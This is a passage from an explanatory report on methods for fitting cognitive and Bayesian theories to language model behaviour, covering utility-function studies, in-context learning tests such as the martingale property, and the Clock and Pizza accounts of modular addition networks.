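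In the cake example, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 with α at 3 gave 17%, 75% and 8% for the three phrases. Weights of 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24 with α at 5 give the same percentages. The presentational weight is tied for largest in the first set and is the smallest in the second, so a researcher who saw only these choices couldn't tell how much the speaker cares about making an impression.

The real experiment is less prone to this problem because it has eight phrases and five ratings. Only informational utility depends on the true rating, so comparing answers about good and bad cakes helps to isolate its weight. The social and presentational weights are harder to separate when φ is low, because a speaker who wants to please the listener and one who wants to seem kind will both favour "amazing". Identifying the sycophancy pattern requires separating these two weights, so a recovery test should concentrate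 on low values of φ.

Such tests can succeed. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports 200 simulated datasets for a theory of how people learn social roles, in which true and recovered values correlated at 0.948 for one parameter and 0.996 for another. But even perfect recovery would show only that the procedure can measure a speaker who follows the theory, not that a language model is such a speaker.

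Model comparison addresses that question by fitting several theories to the same answers. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, insist that the rivals must have a real chance of succeeding. Their own example includes random button-pressing, but also four theories of how people might choose. For politeness, one serious rival would be the same theory without the presentational goal. Another would be that the language model picks the phrase best suited to a cake one star better than the real one.

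The full theory has four free parameters, because the three weights must add up to 1. Without the presentational goal it has two, α and the balance between the other goals. By the Akaike information criterion, the two extra parameters are justified only if they make the answers at least *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable. Comparing the two versions would take no new data, and Yoon and colleagues have already made a similar comparison for people, but it would only rank the theories included in it.

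The theory is not settled even for people. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals While Managing Social Relationships* (Gotzner and Scontras, 2026) tested how people interpret phrases such as "not happy" and "not sad", and did not find the effects that a politeness theory predicted. Instead, people seemed to expect speakers to use negation so that they could later deny having meant anything bad. However, the experiments did find that listeners consider a speaker's wish to protect their own image, which fits the presentational goal.

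### The case for the method

Murthy and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that the theory may be too complex to allow reliable estimates of its parameters, and that its three goals come from studies of people and may not be the best ones for describing language models. The theory also covers only a narrow task. When they had models write their own phrases instead of choosing from eight, the smaller models' phrases did not cover the full range from terrible to amazing.

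They argue that the method is useful because its numbers are easy to interpret and because they change with the prompt, the training data and the choice of starting model. It also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Several results agree with findings from other methods, for example that models change quickly at the start of reinforcement learning and keep biases from their original training. They present the method mainly as a way to form hypotheses and guide training.

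That is a reasonable claim for a method that uses only outputs. Calling the parameters a model's "values" is a stronger claim, because a model could give the same answers by imitating how people in its training text talk about cakes, without representing a listener or weighing any goals.

### One utility function for many choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted a much simpler theory to a much wider range of choices. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

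They then fitted a theory in which every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. With variances of 2, that falls to about 69%.

The theory fitted larger models better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. Some of the fitted values were alarming; for example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

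Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that this result depends on the format. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral option, it answered "No preference" for every pair. They also found that reversing the order of a survey's answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed five leading models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

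Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of these effects. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, reworded questions, typing errors and different labels for the options. They also found that models sometimes pick "A" whatever the order of the options, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. But all of these checks still required the model to choose an option. The theory can represent indifference by giving two outcomes equal utilities, but no single set of utilities predicts both a ranking of countries and "No preference" for every pair. One could add a threshold so that a model picks the neutral option when the difference in utility is small enough, but this new parameter would need its own test.

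It is also unclear which answer better reflects the model. Training may have taught GPT-4o to deny valuing some lives above others, or the forced choice may have produced a preference that affects nothing else it does. A utility function should therefore predict behaviour outside the questions used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

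*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The study then used the preference rankings from these utilities in behavioural experiments, but the preferences failed to work as incentives, as its title indicates. The utilities therefore seem to predict more choices of the same kind much better than they predict what the models will do.

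If a language model estimates that somebody would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical judgements of this kind and concluded that no single utility function summarises them faithfully. The models were estimating a person's preferences rather than their own, so the result doesn't directly contradict the work on forced choices.

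The most direct challenge to a single utility function is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which reports that a theory in which a model switches between several rankings predicts its choices better than a theory with only one. Suppose a model ranks a kayak above a horse and a horse above a parrot half the time, and reverses the ranking the other half. Its choices between any two would split evenly, so a single utility function would describe it as indifferent. But if asked to rank all three at once, an indifferent model should produce all six possible orders, while this one would produce only two, both with the horse in the middle.

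## Bayesian theories of learning from a prompt

The politeness theory and the utility functions describe a language model's choices when its prompt stays much the same, while Bayesian theories of in-context learning describe how its answers change as the prompt supplies more examples. According to the Bayesian theories, the model treats its prompt as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the rule behind the examples, and answers according to how probable each concept is given that evidence.

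Xie and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and the early tests used small networks trained for the purpose. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on large commercial models, using sequences of coin flips.

### Coin flips and hidden patterns

If *x* is the prompt, *y* is what comes next and each *h* is a hypothesis about what produced the prompt, a Bayesian learner predicts

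*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σₕ *P*(*y* | *h*) · *P*(*h* | *x*)

Each hypothesis makes its own prediction, and the learner averages them, giving more weight to the hypotheses that the prompt makes more probable.

Suppose the only two hypotheses are a fair coin and a program that repeats "heads, tails, tails". The learner starts by considering the coin 1,024 times as probable as the program. A flip that fits the pattern is certain under the program and has a probability of ½ under the coin, so each one doubles the odds in favour of the program. After 7 such flips the program has a probability of 11%, after 10 it has 50%, and after 13 it has 89%.

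Bigelow and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. For all nine patterns, the model gave a high probability to "random" after only a few flips, then switched quickly to a high probability for "non-random" past a length that depended on the pattern. In another task, the model had to continue the sequence. One version of GPT-3.5 began with random-looking flips, but after enough repetitions of "heads, tails, tails" it gave nearly all its probability to the 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations that fit the pattern. An older version switched more gradually on the longer patterns and never concentrated its probability as strongly.

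When the researchers asked for random coin flips, GPT-3.5 avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people do. They compared its flips with a simple theory of human behaviour, in which people are less likely to choose an outcome the more often it appeared in the last few flips. If the coin is fair and four of the last five flips were tails, the theory gives tails a probability of 20%. The theory matched GPT-3.5's flips better than independent flips did, but GPT-3.5 also repeated certain long strings more often than the theory predicts.

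The researchers took the sudden switches as evidence that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. The two-hypothesis example shows why this is hard to establish. A learner that selects would switch all at once at the tenth flip, but one that averages would also make most of its change within six flips. Distinguishing them requires knowing how steep the averaging learner's curve should be, which depends on the model's initial hypotheses and their prior probabilities. Researchers cannot observe either in GPT-3.5.

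### Transformers that memorize or generalize

Researchers can avoid this problem by training networks on data whose hidden concepts they choose themselves. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did so with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one task, they trained transformers to predict the next ball in a series drawn from one of *D* urns, each with a different mixture of ball types. The other two tasks were to estimate a linear function from noisy points and to label noisy items. The number of urns, functions or items ranged from 4 to 4,096.

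Two Bayesian strategies suit such a task. The memorizing predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the urns used in training. It gives type *k* the probability

*M*(*k*) = Σᵤ *P*(*u* | draws) · *w*ᵤₖ

where *w*ᵤₖ is the share of type *k* in urn *u*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each urn is proportional to how probable it makes the draws so far. The generalizing predictor assumes that the urn could hold any mixture. If *n*ₖ of the *C* balls drawn so far were of type *k*, and there are *m* types, it gives type *k* the probability

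*G*(*k*) = (*n*ₖ + 1) / (*C* + *m*)

(The paper's appendix has *C* alone below the line, but then the probabilities would add up to more than 1.)

Suppose there are only red and blue balls, and the two training urns were 80% and 20% red. After three reds and a blue, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 76% and the generalizing predictor gives it 67%. If a new urn then produces 20 reds in 20 draws, the generalizing predictor reaches 95%, but the memorizing predictor can't go above 80%, because neither training urn had more red than that.

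To find out which strategy a transformer *h* resembled, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance *d* between its predictions and those of each predictor. They combined the distances as

*r* = (*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)) / *d*(*G*, *M*)

and rescaled the result to (*r* + 1)/2, which they call the relative distance. It is 0 for a transformer that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. If the predictors are 10 units apart and the transformer is 8 from *G* and 2 from *M*, *r* is 0.6 and the relative distance is 0.8. The measure assumes that the transformer lies roughly on a line between the two. A network equally far from both would get 0.5 even if it behaved like neither, so the researchers also reported the separate distances.

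In all three tasks, transformers trained on few urns (or functions or items) memorized, and those trained on many generalized. Those trained on an intermediate number generalized at first, then switched to memorizing as training continued. It seems odd that generalizing came first, because the memorizing predictor nearly always does better on the training data.

### Trading loss against complexity

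The proposed answer is a rational analysis, with the transformer as a learner that prefers simple strategies and makes imperfect use of its data. After *t* training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorizing, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of generalizing, are

η = γ · *t*^(1−α) · Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Δ*L* is the evidence for memorizing, measured by how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is on the training data. Δ*K* is the penalty for that predictor's greater complexity. It equals ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β), where *K* is the length of each predictor in bits. The researchers estimated *K* by compressing each predictor's code and data as far as they could. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so its length grows with *D*.

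The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns log-odds into a probability. The theory then predicts that the transformer will blend the two strategies:

σ(η) · *M* + (1 − σ(η)) · *G*

Early in training, *t* is small, so the penalty dominates and the blend is nearly all *G*. The evidence grows with *t* while the penalty stays fixed, so the blend eventually becomes mostly *M*.

The theory's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them once for each of 72 combinations of task and network settings. Each combination had a grid of 11 training runs at various stages, and they used 80% of its points for the fit. The theory explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear functions, and did about as well on urns, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In classification, its average agreement with the transformer was 0.92. Its probability of memorizing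 also correlated with the relative distance at 0.98 or more in every task, although they had not fitted the theory to that measure. An earlier method, which estimated a separate weight for each point, would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these grids.

The equation also predicts when generalization gives way. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time

*t*\* = (Δ*K* / (γ · Δ*L*))^(1/(1−α))

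If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time. The researchers therefore expected the time to grow faster than the number of urns, and trained some networks for up to 10 million steps to check. It did, though the last two crossovers deviated from the predicted curve because the networks were slower to memorize than the theory required. If the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, Δ*L* is close to zero, and a network might keep generalizing however long it trains.

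Some networks trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) also departed from the theory, stopping partway between the two strategies instead of going all the way to memorizing. Lowering the rate during training helped, but not reliably. In three classification grids, the compressed sizes of the two predictors were almost equal, and the theory fitted well only after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing one by five. They disclose this adjustment, but they made it to fit the results, so those three grids are weak support for their measure of complexity.

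The result is still impressive, because the two strategies follow from the task rather than from the transformers' errors, and three numbers cover many training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues write that the theory's predictive power supports its faithfulness, but in this report's terms it supports only a close match in outputs. The theory doesn't specify whether a half-trained transformer computes *M* and *G* separately and mixes them, or computes something in between directly, and the researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

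### Examples and steering on one scale

Large language models come with no list of training tasks, so nobody can write down their *M* and *G*. In their 2025 study of prompting and steering, Bigelow and colleagues reduced the problem to two concepts: a target concept, such as an unusual way of labelling sentences, and everything else. With *N* examples in the prompt and a steering strength of *m*, the log-odds of the target are

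log-odds = *a* · *m* + *b* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

The probability of an answer that fits the target is the sigmoid of this sum. The constant *b* stands for the prior, the model's leaning before it sees any examples. The last term is the evidence from the examples. Steering adds *a* · *m* whatever the prompt contains, and the researchers interpret this as a change to the prior. (An intermediate equation in the paper puts minus signs in front of the prior and the evidence, which would make examples count against the target. The final equation has the signs shown here.)

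One of their tasks used sentences from financial news. The prompt labelled them positive, neutral or negative, but with the three labels swapped, so the model had to learn the new labelling from the examples. With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the log-odds are *m* − 4 + √*N*.

| Examples | Probability of the new labelling, no steering | With *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
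| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% |

The new labelling becomes more probable than not after 16 examples without steering, and after 9 with it. The general formula for this crossover is

*N*\* = (−(*a* · *m* + *b*) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Another unit of steering would bring it down from 9 to 4, so each unit saves fewer examples than the one before.

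The main experiments asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a certain statement, with a personality or outlook as the target concept. The held-out correlation of 0.98 came from Llama-3.1-8B, for which the predicted and actual crossovers correlated at 0.97. The held-out correlation was 0.96 on the relabelled sentences and 0.87 for harmless personas that the model already tended towards, such as one with an interest in science. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters also gave 0.98, though it needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona.

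The theory covers less than these correlations suggest. It has only two concepts, and the researchers tried only one way of making steering vectors. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in one model, Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The equation also failed under very strong steering, which pushed the answers back towards 50% even when the prompt contained many examples, where the equation predicts near-certainty in one direction or the other.

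For each number of examples, the researchers also averaged the probability over 100 random prompts, because the equation fitted the means better than the raw data. But averaging can produce a smooth curve from sudden switches. The model might jump from 0% to 100% by the fourth example on 12 of the 100 prompts, by the ninth on 27 and by the sixteenth on 50. The average would then match the unsteered column of the table, although the probability didn't rise gradually on any prompt. The fit therefore can't show whether the model selects a hypothesis or averages over several, which is the question the coin flips raised.

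### Belief or a logistic curve

Without the labels "prior" and "evidence", the equation is a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. A bank could use the same form to predict from income and debt whether a borrower will default, and nobody would call that sum a belief.

The fit does support part of the theory. Over the range where the equation holds, steering and examples add up on a single scale, whereas steering could have multiplied the effect of each example or worked only on short prompts. Steering also acts on the activations, so this is more direct evidence about what happens inside the network than the politeness study had. Half of the persona statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a vector that merely made "Yes" more probable would not have produced the result.

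The fit gives much less support to calling one term the prior and the other the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. But a fixed amount of extra evidence would do that too. The second column of percentages in the example above could come from a prior of −3 and the evidence from the examples, or from a prior of −4 and one more unit of evidence.

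The exponent doesn't come from Bayes' rule either. If every example is an independent piece of evidence of the same strength, 16 examples should count 16 times as much as one, but with α at 0.5 they count only 4 times as much. The researchers added α because earlier work had found that language models learn from long prompts at this kind of declining rate. The correction is reasonable, but it gives the theory the kind of freedom that Cooper and Peebles complained of, because it accounts for a departure from the ideal learner by adding a limit.

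A better test would use contradictory examples. The derivation of the equation counts the labels that fit the target, subtracts those that don't, and multiplies the difference by *N*^(−α). In the main experiments every example fitted the target, so nothing was subtracted. Suppose 6 of 36 examples use the old labelling. With the values above, the evidence is (30 − 6)/√36 = 4, which cancels the prior and leaves the model at 50%. A curve that depends only on the number of examples would still predict 88%. A result near 50% would better justify calling what the examples provide "evidence". Even then, the model might be tallying labels without representing the probability of any concept. To find out, researchers would have to swap the relevant activations between prompts.

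### The martingale test

Bayesian learning also has consequences that researchers can check without fitting a curve. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one called the martingale property. It concerns data whose order doesn't matter, such as the results of separate patients in a drug trial. If *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ are the results so far, then for every *k* above zero and every possible result *z*,

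*P*(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = *P*(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ)

A learner should make the same prediction about the next patient as about one further down the list. So if it fills in the patients in between with its own guesses, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the guesses contain no new information.

The generalizing predictor for urns has this property. After three reds and a blue, it gives red a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. If it then generates a red, its next prediction is 5/7, and if it generates a blue, its next prediction is 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3. A learner that started at 2/3 but went to 80% after its own red and 50% after its own blue would average 70%, so it would have become more confident of red from its own outputs alone. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

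Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a learner whose predictions don't depend on the order of the data behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner with some prior. Every such learner has the martingale property, so a model that lacks it isn't Bayesian about data whose order doesn't matter. This test lets the researchers reject every prior at once, whereas a poor fit to one Bayesian formula might only mean that the formula had the wrong prior. A model that always answers 50% has the property but learns nothing, so they also checked how fast each model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more data.

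One paper tested six models, from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4, by giving them lists of numbers drawn from a known distribution and having them continue the lists many times. When the prompt held 50 zeros and ones and the models generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when the models generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, all the models in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from it when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and illnesses. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would. The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

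Falck and colleagues did not expect transformers to satisfy the property perfectly, since nothing in their design enforces it. They point out that small errors add up over a long continuation. If a model goes wrong on 1% of its steps, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. The failures on long lists may therefore show only that the models are imperfect. The failures on bell-curve data are more serious, because they occurred within 50 steps and the researchers had removed outliers. However, the data were artificial and the models are now old.

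This result is consistent with the good fit of the equation for examples and steering, because a learner that followed the equation exactly would also fail the test. In the illustration, the unsteered model gives the new labelling a probability of 50% after 16 examples. If the model then adds an example of its own, that example will follow the new labelling half the time. When it does, the probability rises to 53%. When it doesn't, the evidence falls to (16 − 1)/√17 and the probability drops to 41%. The average is 47%, three percentage points lower than before the model added its example. An equation can therefore predict a model's answers very well, and be written in terms of belief, without describing a coherent Bayesian learner.

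### Replies to the test

Wurgaft and colleagues answer that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Some earlier researchers had called the generalizing strategy non-Bayesian because it isn't the best one for the training tasks. But that strategy is the best one if the learner starts with a preference for simplicity, and Wurgaft and colleagues cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given that preference and an inefficient use of data. This is a fair answer to the objection about the training tasks, but it doesn't cover a model that fails the martingale test, because no choice of prior can account for that failure.

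Another reply is the weaker claim, made in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), that the models are Bayesian on average but not in individual cases. A theory fitted to averages over 100 prompts is most naturally read as a claim about the average.

Other papers accept these departures from Bayesian behaviour and work around them. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a method for separating a model's sources of uncertainty that assumes the model behaves in a Bayesian way. The method therefore tries to make the order of the examples irrelevant and filters out generated data that break the assumption. This may make it more reliable, but the filtered outputs are not evidence that the model is Bayesian.

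Prior-fitted networks come closer to the ideal because people train them on artificial data to imitate Bayesian predictions. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for their use, they become slightly too confident over the first few generated steps and then satisfy the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also found drift in the first steps when language models generated a series of answers to a question. Extra training with a penalty for inconsistency greatly reduced this drift. This kind of coherence therefore depends partly on training, so a Bayesian theory that is wrong about a model may be nearly right about it after a little more training.

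## Many theories that fit, or no short one

The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to a steered language model works equally well whether steering changes the model's prior belief or adds evidence. Psychologists met a general form of this problem in the 1970s, while arguing about whether people think in pictures. The opposite problem may also arise, where the network follows no rule short enough to write down.

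### Pictures in the head

People can count the windows in a friend's living room by picturing it. Psychologists disagreed about what the mind stores when people do this. Some thought that a mental image is like a picture, with its parts laid out in space. Others thought that the mind stores propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, and uses the same kind for what people see and what they read. John Anderson, the creator of ACT-R, had argued for propositions, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he concluded that behavioural experiments alone could not settle the question.

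His reason was that a representation does nothing until some process uses it. An experiment always tests the two together, so a theorist who changes the representation can make up for it by changing the process. Anderson describes a theory by three functions. *E* encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, *T* transforms one representation into another, and *D* turns a representation into a response. Suppose a rival theory encodes the same stimuli differently, and a function *f* translates the original theory's representations into the rival's, with *f*⁻¹ translating them back. The rival can then use the processes

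*T*\* = *f* · *T* · *f*⁻¹

*D*\* = *D* · *f*⁻¹

where the function on the right is applied first. At each step, the rival translates its representation back into the original form, does what the original theory would do, and translates the result. It gives the same responses through a matching series of steps. If each step also takes the same time, it predicts the same reaction times.

Anderson illustrates this with a 1973 experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. According to a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. According to a propositional theory, the mind stores a list of statements about the letter's lines and the angles of its main points, and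 imitates the rotation by changing those angles by the same small amount at each step. If a step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps in either theory.

The formula for *T*\* guarantees only a clumsy imitation, which would turn the list into a grid and back at every step. Changing the angles directly has the same effect with much less work. Anderson says he has found a simpler process of this kind in every case he has examined.

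However, the proof requires the rival theory to keep every distinction between stimuli that the original keeps. A list that gave a letter's name but not its tilt could not imitate the rotation, because *f*⁻¹ could not recover the right grid from it. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) objected to the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of competing theories. He also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. If he was right about real theories, Anderson's proof is valid but applies to fewer of them than Anderson thought.

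Anderson looked for other grounds on which to choose. A theory with one abstract code for pictures and words is simpler because it needs only one set of laws, but special codes may be more efficient. INTERLISP, a programming language of the time, could store everything as lists, but its designers added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some kinds of information. Anderson found it plausible that the mind has special codes for the same reason. He thought that observing the brain directly could settle the question in principle, but that nobody was close to doing so. Evidence that the right half of the brain specialises in spatial tasks did not settle it, because the right half could be where the mind keeps its propositions about space.

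Researchers who study a language model have an advantage because they know its basic operations and can read its activations, although more than one theory may still fit the results of tests on those activations. They also know how many layers the model has. If a network has 80 layers and performs one translation in each, they can rule out any theory that needs 200 successive translations to process one token.

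Anderson advised psychologists to build a theory that explained all the results on imagery, and not to worry about whether it was unique. No theory in 1978 came close to explaining them all, and an experiment that refutes a theory also refutes all its exact imitations. His advice is good for someone who wants to predict behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who claims that a language model weighs three goals, because a theory in which the model weighs no goals could make the same predictions.

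### Arguing backwards from a fit

Most competing theories are not exact imitations of each other, but a good fit can still seem to prove more than it does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how neuroscientists argue from the success of a neural network to conclusions about the brain. They found that many published arguments have this form:

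1. If a network correlates with data from people, it does what people do.
2. This network correlates with data from people.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would defend the first premise. That premise implies that a network that doesn't do what people do can't correlate with data from people. Yet networks that classify ordinary photographs much as people do can mistake a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. Researchers who see this mistake usually say that the network needs different training or a different design, not that the correlation on ordinary photographs was never there.

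Researchers can defend the reverse premise, that if a network does what people do, it will correlate with data from people. But inferring from the correlation that the network does what people do would then be a mistake, called affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a burst pipe could also have wet it. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Studying the gears in one clock wouldn't teach a person about the microchip in the other.

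The argument is just as weak when the network is what needs explaining. If a language model weighs honesty against kindness as the politeness theory describes, its choices will fit the theory's formula. But its choices could also fit the formula for some other reason. A bad fit, however, does show that the theory doesn't describe the model. For example, a model that fails a fair martingale test is not Bayesian about the data in that test.

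Guest and Martin's analysis concerns proof, which scientists rarely have. The two object less to researchers who say that a close match "may" indicate a similar process. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the match would be if the processes were different. Suppose a theory and its only rival start out equally probable, and a fit as good as the observed one has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true. Bayes' rule then raises the theory's probability to only 53% if the fit has a probability of 0.8 under the rival, but to 90% if it has a probability of 0.1. If the rival is one of Anderson's exact imitations, the fit has a probability of 0.9 under both, so the theory stays at 50%.

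A researcher learns most from data for which rival theories make different predictions. A close fit by one theory can't show how much its predictions differ from those of its rivals, and few studies that fit cognitive theories to language models test serious rivals.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks that do modular addition are a real case where two theories predict the same answers. Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping at 59, to see whether they all used the method that Nanda and colleagues had recently found in one such network.

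That method, called the Clock, is easiest to follow with 12 numbers. The network represents the numbers as points around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and adds their angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network represents each angle only by the two coordinates of its point, so it has to multiply coordinates to add angles. The formula is cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* · cos *B* − sin *A* · sin *B*. The attention step can do this multiplication.

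In the other method, the Pizza, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. For example, 12 + 1, 5 + 8 and 10 + 3 all come to 1, and their midpoints lie on the line from 15 degrees to 195 degrees. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This takes averages and absolute values, which ordinary network layers can compute easily.

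The two methods give each possible answer *c* a different score, where *w* is the angle between one number and the next:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, the correct answers get these scores:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
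|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 1 + 7 because those numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the scores for near opposites are low. The networks make up for this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

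Zhong and colleagues compared a network that had ordinary attention with one whose attention always treated the two numbers equally. Both could learn to add perfectly, so their final answers did not distinguish them, but their scores did. In the network with fixed attention, the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who had tested only the Clock might have accepted it, although the researchers concluded that this network did not use it.

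They also measured how small changes in each number's vector would affect the scores. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the same change to either vector should have the same effect. The similarity between the effects was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the other. When the researchers kept only three circles, accuracy fell to 91.4% in the network with fixed attention and stayed at 100% in the other, as one would expect if only the first had trouble with near opposites.

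When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. But only about a third of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones, arranged their numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one general plan, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, the neurons tied to each circle narrow the answer to a group of numbers that are close together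 on that circle, and only the correct answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of circles a network needs would grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which the sums wrap), and their networks followed that pattern closely.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and argued that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to groups of neurons just after the attention step. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these inputs would have lain on the edge of a circle. Instead, they filled a disc in both networks, as midpoints do. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when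 the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of the Pizza.

This is strong evidence against the original description of the Clock network. It doesn't account for everything that Zhong and colleagues found, since their two networks responded differently to changes in the input vectors. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store their lists differently. Programmers could reasonably disagree about whether these two programs use the same algorithm.

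Zhong and colleagues' method was better than comparing answers, even if their account of the Clock network was wrong. Anderson's exact imitations would match in every score, whereas the Clock and the Pizza match only in the answer chosen. Cognitive theories of language models often predict probabilities, which gives researchers more chances to tell theories apart. But the Clock and Pizza networks had a single layer and a task that can be defined in one sentence, and researchers with complete access to them still disagreed two years later.

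### Arithmetic from many small rules

The Clock and the Pizza are both short. A network could instead get its answers from many small rules that don't combine into anything short.

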